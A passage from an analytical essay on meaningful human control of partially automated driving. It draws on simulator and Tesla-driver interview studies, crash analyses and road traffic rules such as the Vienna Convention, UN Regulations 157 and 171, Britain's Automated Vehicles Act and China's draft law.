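They also suggest that an early reaction needs only a small correction, which the driver barely notices, while a late one needs a large correction that feels like real control. People do tend to perceive their own movements as weaker than they are, but the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Under shared control, more torque conflict was associated with a stronger sense of control, as the explanation predicts, but the driver's peak torque had no detectable link with that sense.

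Whichever explanation is right, a high control rating does not show that a driver could have avoided the motorcyclist. If a carmaker chose between two designs by asking drivers how much control they felt, it could pick the one that made them react later.

### Understood by a recorded path

Drivers in the simulator rated the car as understanding them better when the automation pushed against them less, although nothing in the simulator could understand a driver. The automation could yield to a driver's steering, but its target path was recorded in advance and its settings never changed.

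Suppose a driver wants to stay in the opposite lane a little longer to give the motorcyclist room. If the recorded path also returns late, she feels no resistance and concludes that the car is responding to the same concern. But the path would have been the same if she had wanted to return early. It matched what she wanted by luck, so the automation fails the tracking test, which checks whether the behaviour changes when a reason changes.

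George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning may be enough to make drivers feel understood, without any intelligence in the car. Such tuning is useful for comfort, but it would be a bad way to demonstrate meaningful human control. A carmaker could improve drivers' ratings by weakening the motor, without making the automation any better at working out what the driver wanted or why.

Torque conflict shows that the driver and the automation disagree, but not which of them is mistaken, so low conflict is not always good. In this experiment, the driver was right and the automation wrong at every failure. But a motor also creates conflict when it keeps a driver from steering into a vehicle in her blind spot. George and colleagues say future experiments should prioritize situations in which the automation outperforms the human.

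Drivers felt fairly responsible under both shared and traded control, with no clear difference between the two. One driver felt less responsible when shared control forced certain moves, and another when traded control left their hands with nothing to do. But the researchers had told all the drivers beforehand that it was their job to intervene, and this seems to have been enough for most of them to accept responsibility. People may therefore accept responsibility for a car whether or not they can control it. Onlookers seem to make the same mistake. Research by Niek Beckers and others found that people blame drivers of partly automated cars even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

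### Ninety-nine conversations about Tesla

The simulated car failed about once every 100 seconds, and its drivers knew that it might. Someone who owns a car with Level 2 automation can go much longer without a failure, and so has far more time to become complacent. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 99 people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of Tesla's more capable system that also worked on city streets. It left out four other interviews, which were in German.

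The interviewers had asked about safety, trust and everyday use, not meaningful human control, so the researchers had to look for evidence of it in the transcripts. To assess tracking, they searched for passages about four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, blind spot monitoring and lane keeping. They coded each passage for whether the feature behaved as Tesla describes it, as a proxy for the maker's expectations, and whether the driver felt safe or trusted the feature, as a proxy for the driver's.

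| Behaved as Tesla describes | Driver felt safe or trusted it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The car braked for a vehicle whose sudden stop the driver had missed |
| Yes | No | The car stayed in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles |
| No | No | The car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist |
| No | Yes | None found |

More than 80% of the passages about lane keeping and blind spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Emergency braking and collision warnings had prevented collisions, but they had also missed debris on the road and reacted to oncoming cars that posed no threat. One driver's display restarted every few seconds and sounded a collision alarm each time.

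The most important cases for tracking are those in which the car behaved as Tesla described but not as the driver expected. One driver complained that the car braked for a vehicle turning about 200 metres ahead, which would easily have cleared the road in time, and worried about being hit from behind. The warning had worked as designed, so an inspector who compared the car only with its specification would have passed it, even though the car did not account for the risk of a rear-end collision, which the driver had good reason to care about.

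The coding depended on judgement, and Suryana and colleagues recommend that future studies check it with a second coder. In one case, a car stayed in the left lane after it became a turning lane, then drove straight on. They write that lane keeping still worked, since the car kept to its lane, but they coded the feature as failing. Coding it as working would have been just as defensible, and would have put the case among those in which only the driver was dissatisfied.

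### Feeling safe when the car does something unexpected

In an earlier paper, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed the same interviews for manoeuvres instead of safety features. They asked whether the car accelerated, braked, changed lane and kept its lane as the driver wanted. The following totals combine their counts for the four manoeuvres.

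| Driver's perception | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

No driver felt unsafe when the car did what they wanted. Drivers commented on safety in 50 cases in which the car did something else, and in 13 of those they still felt safe. A carmaker that relied on reports of feeling unsafe would have missed about a quarter of these failures.

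The pattern is probably less clear-cut than it looks from the zero, because the researchers judged both the car's behaviour and the driver's feelings from the driver's own words. A driver who felt unsafe would naturally say the car had done something wrong. Recordings from the cars could have provided an independent check.

Some of the 13 cases also look more like successes than failures. One driver was impressed that Autopilot kept choosing lanes that did not look faster but proved faster about ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track because the car did not do what the driver expected. But on the proximity scale, the car departed from a proximal reason (stay in the lane that looks faster) and served a more distal one (arrive sooner). Both studies come close to treating reasons as expectations, even though a car can serve its driver's reasons well by doing something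 the driver did not expect.

Other drivers felt safe because they could easily correct the car. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. The driver and car together responded to the driver's reasons, even though the automation alone did not. That is enough for tracking as long as the driver keeps a foot on the accelerator.

### Drivers who know the rules and relax

Suryana and colleagues applied the tracing condition to the driver, because Tesla's instructions make drivers answerable for the car. They looked for knowledge (keeping both hands on the wheel and staying alert), the capacity to correct the car, and acceptance of responsibility.

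Thirty-nine drivers described keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 described using one. Nineteen clearly agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and one of them expected to "lose in court" if they blamed Autopilot. These counts include only drivers who raised each point, so the other 80 did not necessarily reject responsibility.

Drivers who knew the rule often didn't follow it. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to register on the sensor, or jiggled the wheel when a prompt appeared. Twenty-eight drivers said their readiness to correct the car depended on which system they were using. They held the wheel and watched closely with Full Self-Driving Beta, which made more mistakes, and one described being "hyper aware". With Autopilot on a familiar motorway, they looked at the scenery. One driver said they felt less prepared with Autopilot because it had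 made fewer mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation," because reliable machines make their supervisors less fit to supervise. In a proposition accompanying his dissertation, Suryana goes further and states that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is true, it is a strong argument against relying on drivers as supervisors, because even a good system would have to seem dangerous for them to keep feeling responsible.

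Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither Tesla system fully satisfies meaningful human control. The evidence supports this for tracking, at least in bad light, on badly marked roads and in emergencies. For tracing, it supports a narrower conclusion, that many drivers, whom Tesla had made responsible, were least ready when they trusted the car most. A driver may keep both hands on the wheel as instructed without understanding what the car can do or knowing that it cannot detect debris. But tracing requires only one suitable person, who might work at Tesla, and the study interviewed no engineers.

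The interviews may even understate the problem. The researchers recruited enthusiasts through Tesla forums and social media, and Tesla had selected users of the Beta partly by their safety scores. These drivers may know the system better than ordinary buyers do. They may also have overstated how carefully they drove, since they were talking to a researcher on video.

### Which condition failed in three crashes

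Researchers can interview only drivers who are still able to talk about their mistakes. Calvert and colleagues concluded that both tracking and tracing had failed in each of the three crashes described earlier.

| Crash | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and lorry, Florida, 2016 | Did not detect the lorry, warn or brake | Took no detectable action |
| Uber test car and pedestrian, Arizona, 2018 | Detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before impact and the need to brake 1.3 seconds before, but did not brake | Was distracted and intervened less than a second before impact |
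| Tesla and parked police car, California, 2018 | Possibly followed unclear road markings | Unknown |

Their argument about tracking is only that people had an obvious reason to avoid the collision and the car did not respond to that reason. By this standard, almost any crash that nobody wanted would count as a failure of tracking. The original definition allows for occasional errors, so it also matters whether the car would have responded in similar circumstances.

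The car in the Florida crash would probably have failed again in a similar situation. Investigators found that its emergency braking had worked as designed, which suggests that the design could not deal with a lorry crossing in this way. The Uber car would have failed in any similar emergency because its emergency braking was disabled. Tracking clearly failed in both cases. For the California crash, Calvert and colleagues had only press reports of police statements, which do not show whether the fault was systematic.

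For the tracing condition, the argument that the drivers could not judge their own ability to react relies on general research into supervision, since the state of two of the three drivers was unknown. The argument is strongest for the Uber crash, where the software determined that the car had to brake only 1.3 seconds before impact. That is less than half the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so even an alarm at that moment would have come too late for most people.

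Letting the car brake was a better remedy than sounding an alarm at first detection. An alarm might have helped, since an average driver would have had 3.3 seconds left after taking over, and stopping from 60 km/h takes about 2.1 seconds of hard braking. But drivers would soon learn to ignore alarms if the car sounded one for every object it could not yet identify.

None of the crashes involved a gap in operational control at the moment of transition, because the automation steered until the driver took over. Calvert and colleagues use this to show why operational control is the wrong thing to check, since the car could always hand control to the driver, even if the driver was unable to use it.

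Three crashes are too few to show how common such failures are. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) draws on a workshop where 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government reported similar weaknesses in cars already on the road. Most concerned tracing: drivers overestimate the automation, lose skills they no longer practise, and sometimes do not know whether it is on (mode confusion). For tracking, the main worry was that many systems have no adequate backup if the human fails to respond.

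This is informed opinion, not a measurement, and the paper does not rank the problems. It also mistakenly states that a Level 3 driver must remain vigilant at all times, which is the rule for Level 2. Drivers confuse the two levels as well.

### Driver capacity is not a fixed number

A model that gives each driver a fixed capacity will overstate the benefit of better automation. Let f be the number of times per 1,000 hours that a car makes a dangerous mistake, and c the share of those mistakes that the driver corrects. Then

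uncorrected mistakes = f·(1 − c).

If a carmaker halves f from 10 to 5, the result depends on how much the driver relaxes, assuming invented but plausible values of c.

| Car and driver | f | c | Uncorrected mistakes per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 10 | 95% | 0.50 |
| New software, driver unchanged | 5 | 95% | 0.25 |
| New software, driver slightly less ready | 5 | 92% | 0.40 |
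| New software, driver much less ready | 5 | 85% | 0.75 |

Halving the car's mistakes makes driving safer only if the share of them that the driver misses stays below twice its earlier value. In the last row that share triples, so the car that makes fewer mistakes is more dangerous. None of the studies measured c, so they can't show which row describes a real Tesla. But the interviews give good reason to expect c to fall as f does, and a model that holds c constant rules that out.

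The score that Calvert and Mecacci proposed in 2020 does let capacity change, but for a human driver it may change in the wrong direction. With their reported values, capacity is the share of past encounters that did not go badly. A driver with one bad encounter in ten has a capacity of 0.90, which rises to 0.99 after 90 more encounters without incident. But the Tesla users said that a long run of good experience made them stop watching.

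The rule ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility has to hold at each moment of a trip. A driver may satisfy it in city traffic and violate it an hour later on an empty motorway, with the same car and training. A takeover time measured in a short experiment may be shorter than the time a driver needs at the end of a long, quiet drive.

Estimating a driver's capacity as it changes is difficult. Drivers' sense of control may mislead, as the simulator results suggest, and the weight of a hand can trigger a steering-wheel sensor even when the driver isn't paying attention. The experts at the workshop favoured continuous assessment of drivers, with regular checks that keep pace with software updates. This would detect lost skills and outdated knowledge better than a single driving test at 18. But a driver who knows she is being tested will pay attention, so the result would be a poor measure of her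 readiness in everyday driving.

A car could instead record how quickly its driver corrects its real mistakes, much as the simulator did. This would measure her readiness when she isn't expecting a test, but the data would accumulate slowly. If the car makes five dangerous mistakes per 1,000 hours, collecting ten reactions would take 2,000 hours, or more than five years at an hour a day.

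## Control requirements in road traffic law

Traffic law required drivers to control their vehicles long before philosophers asked when control is meaningful. For automated cars, lawmakers have added other criteria, such as whether a driver can override the system, whether a driver is watching the road, or whether a company is responsible for the car. A car can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

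### A driver who can control the car

Under Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, every moving vehicle must have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Article 13 requires the driver to be in a position to perform every necessary manoeuvre. As a condition, this is

for every moment t and every manoeuvre m that is necessary at t, the driver is able to perform m at t.

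A sleeping driver fails this test, although she passes Kalman's test of controllability. Article 13 also requires drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop short of any foreseeable obstacle. In the earlier example of the stationary lorry, the driver could stop in time if she reacted in one second, but not if she took two. Whether she had her car under control therefore depends on the reaction time a court expects of someone supervising automation.

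Two amendments weakened the link between control and the driver's ability. Since 2016, a system that influences driving has counted as compatible with the driver's duties if

it meets the international vehicle regulations, or the driver can override it or switch it off.

The second alternative concerns authority rather than ability, so a car whose brake pedal always works would satisfy it even if the driver never had time to press the pedal.

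Since 2022, Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with technical regulations and with national law on its operation. The article applies only in the country whose law allows the system. The Convention thus allows such a vehicle to operate with nobody steering, but leaves it to other rules to establish whether the vehicle responds to human reasons and who can answer for its behavior.

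### Ten seconds to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. This makes tracking easier because the car will not normally encounter cyclists whose reasons it must respond to.

When the system needs the driver, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill. Except after a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the demand.

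For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. The regulation sets 4 metres per second squared as the normal limit for braking in this manoeuvre. If the car keeps a constant speed v until it starts to brake, the distance d to the event must satisfy

d ≥ 10·v + v²/(2·4).

At 100 km/h, the demand must come at least 374 metres before the exit, and at 130 km/h at least 524 metres. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event, so the driver may have much less time. But the car must be able to stop by itself before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, from any speed at which the system operates.

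This arrangement is sounder than a takeover time budget alone, because safety doesn't depend on how fast the driver reacts. It comes close to satisfying ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility, as long as the driver isn't held responsible under national law for the seconds when the car is still driving.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver at once and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 45 seconds before the demand, or 1.6 kilometres at 130 km/h. This delay is less alarming than it would be at Level 2 because the automation is still driving.

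Some of the rules are close to tests of tracking for one reason, safety. For example, the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

v_rel/(2·6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared and the second for a short delay. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the car must avoid it whenever the time to collision exceeds 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres. (The other vehicle must also keep its speed and have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.) An inspector can stage this on a test track and see whether the car responds, without waiting for it to happen in traffic.

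The regulation also lets the system weaken or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. This conflicts with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system "at any time". The exception is better for tracking than an unrestricted override, as in the earlier case of the vehicle in the driver's blind spot.

Road traffic law gives less attention to tracing. The car must store data on how the system and the driver interacted, and an investigator could use them to learn whether the person or the system was driving. The data would not show whether the driver, or anyone at the carmaker, understood what the system could do.

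### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

At Level 2, the driver remains responsible throughout. *UN Regulation No 171*, which the Official Journal of the European Union published in 2024, therefore requires the car to monitor whether her hands are on the wheel and her eyes are on the road. Above 10 km/h, the car must ask for her hands after at most five seconds, or ten if it can confirm that she is looking where she should. If she looks away, it must respond as follows:

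| Time since she looked away | Latest response by the car | Distance covered at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Request to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 seconds | More urgent request, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take direct control | 390 m |
| 18 seconds | Start of an automatic safe stop | 540 m |

If the lorry appeared 100 metres ahead just as she looked away, she would reach it in 3.3 seconds, before the first request was due.

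A glance of 0.2 seconds can count as looking back at the road. A driver who alternated 4.8 seconds of looking away with such glances would watch the road only 4% of the time and never reach the five-second limit. The regulation therefore also requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances away, but lets them choose the method.

Even perfect monitoring of hands and eyes would test attention at most. The introduction to Regulation 171 states that present systems cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement. The driver in the earlier example, who rests her hands on the wheel while thinking about work, would pass if she faced forwards. The introduction also warns that drivers supervise a system less as it gets better, as many Tesla users described in interviews.

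Under another rule, a driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres. In the earlier example of haptic shared control, the driver needed 8.4 newton metres to steer around the box against the stiffest motor, so that motor would narrowly meet the limit. The rule ensures that she can steer around an obstacle despite the motor, but it does not address whether she notices the obstacle in time.

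Regulation 171 comes closest to tracking in its rule on manoeuvres that the system proposes and the driver confirms. The system may propose a manoeuvre only if there is a justifiable reason for it, and may start it only if "the reason for the manoeuvre still exists". If a car proposes to overtake a tractor, the driver agrees, and the tractor then turns off into a field, the car must stay in its lane. This is the second half of the tracking condition, ¬R □→ ¬A, which means that without the reason, the car would not act. But the regulation does not specify whose reasons count or how to weigh them.

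On tracing, the regulation requires carmakers to explain the system's limits in language that non-technical people understand, and forbids them from misleading customers about what the system can do. Its introduction acknowledges that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers read and understand this material. The driver is therefore legally responsible even if she lacks the knowledge that tracing requires.

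Regulators are considering letting drivers take their hands off the wheel more often. An April 2026 proposal would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on roads similar to motorways without asking drivers to hold the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle regulations. A related proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), combines this with better monitoring of driver disengagement and would also cover manoeuvres that the system initiates away from motorways. A hand resting on the wheel is weak evidence of control, so dropping that check would lose little if the new monitoring worked. But in an emergency, drivers would need time to take hold of the wheel again.

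### Europe's decision on Tesla

EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's supervised driving system, following a delay reported in The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted.

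After France, Germany and others pressed Tesla for changes, the company tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the system from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. It also reduced how far the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

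The speed change is the clearest improvement in tracking. A driver's wish to go faster is a proximal reason, and the old setting let it outweigh the legislator's more distal reason for the limit. The 2024 version of Regulation 171 is stricter, since it does not let drivers set any default margin above the limit. The new name may help with tracing, because a driver is more likely to understand her role if the product's name does not contradict it, while tighter monitoring helps only with attention.

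The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group in Brussels, objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a single national approval could lead to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe. The type of road matters because Regulation 157 keeps its Level 3 systems on roads such as motorways, away from cyclists and pedestrians, whereas a Level 2 system in a city meets them constantly and relies on the driver to notice whatever it misses. The system that depends on human attention therefore has the harder task, even though it is less capable.

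### A company that answers for the car

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the absence of human control part of its definition of self-driving. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if

- equipment, and not a person, controls its motion
- nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately
- it can travel safely and legally.

A car that relies on constant supervision therefore fails the requirement, even if its driver is attentive. This requirement is almost the reverse of the Vienna Convention's original rule. It avoids the problem at Level 2, where a driver can be responsible for more than she is able to do.

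Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, which is responsible to the government for how the vehicle drives. If the car needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". She cannot be guilty of an offence arising from how the car drives itself, such as running a red light, but she still has other duties, such as insuring it. After a transition demand, she keeps this immunity for a set period and loses it if she has not taken over by the end. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to have the full scheme running in late 2027.

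Naming a company ensures that there is somebody to fine or suspend, but tracing requires a person who understands the system. The taxi company with the informed engineer and the uninformed manager could still be an authorised entity. The Act partly closes this gap because it can require companies to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information they give the government, and who can be prosecuted if it is false or misleading. That person has a strong motive to find out what the engineer knows, but the requirement doesn't establish that they understand the answer. It also covers only the company's information, not every decision about how the car drives.

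The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. They could help to close the gap in moral accountability.

The legal meaning of safe driving will depend partly on a statement of safety principles. The Act requires these principles to be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the government's 2026 draft covers obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users, among other things. ITS UK, the trade association for transport technology, supports the draft but wants clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

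Its request is reasonable because two good principles can conflict, as they do when a car is behind a cyclist on a road with double lines. Unless the final statement or the guidance on it settles such cases, the carmaker will decide which principle takes priority.

### The last second before a violation

China is considering a simpler rule in a revised Road Traffic Safety Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began reading for the first time on 25 August 2026. According to *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (第一财经 [Yicai], 2026), the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is active. The ordinary rules would apply when automated driving is inactive or the car has only driver assistance, so drivers of Level 2 cars would still be fined.

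Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes the draft law as shifting liability to automakers for both violations and crashes at Level 3. The provision that Yicai reports covers only who must deal with a traffic violation, which does not necessarily determine who compensates a person injured in a crash.

Let a(t) be 1 if automated driving is active at time t and 0 if not. The rule is then

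the manufacturer answers for a violation at time t if and only if a(t) = 1.

If the system switches itself off one second before the car runs a red light at 60 km/h, the driver has 17 metres to notice, take over and brake. A literal reading still makes her responsible, because a(t) is 0. In 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily, 2026), Ji Xuehong, who heads a car industry research centre at North China University of Technology, raised the problem of proving who was driving. He wants cars to keep tamper-proof records of the system's state, the time of any takeover and the signals to the brakes and steering. He also suggests that carmakers bear more of the burden of proof, because they hold the data.

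Better records would show when the system switched off, but one second would still be too little time for a driver to take over. A fairer rule would keep the manufacturer responsible until the driver had taken over or had been given enough time to do so. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 works roughly like this, and UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to keep driving after it signals the driver to take over. If the driver switched the system off herself and then ran a red light, she should be responsible immediately.

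China also has a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, which is due to take effect in July 2027. The standard may reduce the number of violations, but the draft law has the same limitation for tracing as the British scheme.

### Evidence of safety instead of a driver

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the new UN regulation as No. 185, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that it will take effect in January 2027.

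Manufacturers will have to make a safety case, a structured and evidence-based argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), they must also have audited procedures for managing safety, monitor their vehicles in service, report on the vehicles' performance and store driving data.

This suits vehicles whose software nobody can fully inspect, but a vehicle can be low-risk without being responsive to reasons. A taxi that always waited behind cyclists could have an excellent safety case, even if it held up an ambulance. An audit of a company's procedures could do more for tracing if the auditors asked whether the people who approve the software understand its known flaws. If they check only that every task is assigned to someone, the company with the uninformed manager would pass.

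Monitoring after approval also changes who bears the risk. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) studied the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems and concluded that it never resolves the uncertainties before approval. Regulators and carmakers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, which makes the public subjects of an experiment. Although the cyclists who share the road with these cars have not agreed to take part, monitoring is still better than approving a car once and never checking it again, since a software update can change how the car responds.

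### One crash under different rules

The criteria lead to different verdicts on the driver who hit the lorry. Suppose her hands were on the wheel, her eyes were on the road, and she took two seconds to brake.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 13 | She lacked control if two seconds was the best she could do, and had it if she could have reacted in one |
| Vienna Convention, 2016 amendment | Met, since she could override the system with the brake |
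| Regulation 171, driver monitoring | Met, since no warning was due |
| British Act | The car is not self-driving, so she answers as its driver |
| Chinese draft law | Ordinary rules apply, so she answers for any violation |
| Tracking | Not met if the system would also miss similar lorries and drivers would usually react too late |
| Tracing | Met only if she or someone else could understand this danger and their own responsibility for it |

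Under Regulation 157, a car with a Level 3 system would have had to stop by itself, so the driver's reaction time would not have mattered.

The Convention, the two older UN regulations and the British Act do not use the academic models of meaningful human control, and published accounts of Regulation 185 and the Chinese draft do not mention them. Regulation 157 does refer to mathematical models of an attentive human driver as guidance on which collisions a system should avoid, but these are engineering models of reaction and braking and include no scores for anyone's reasons.
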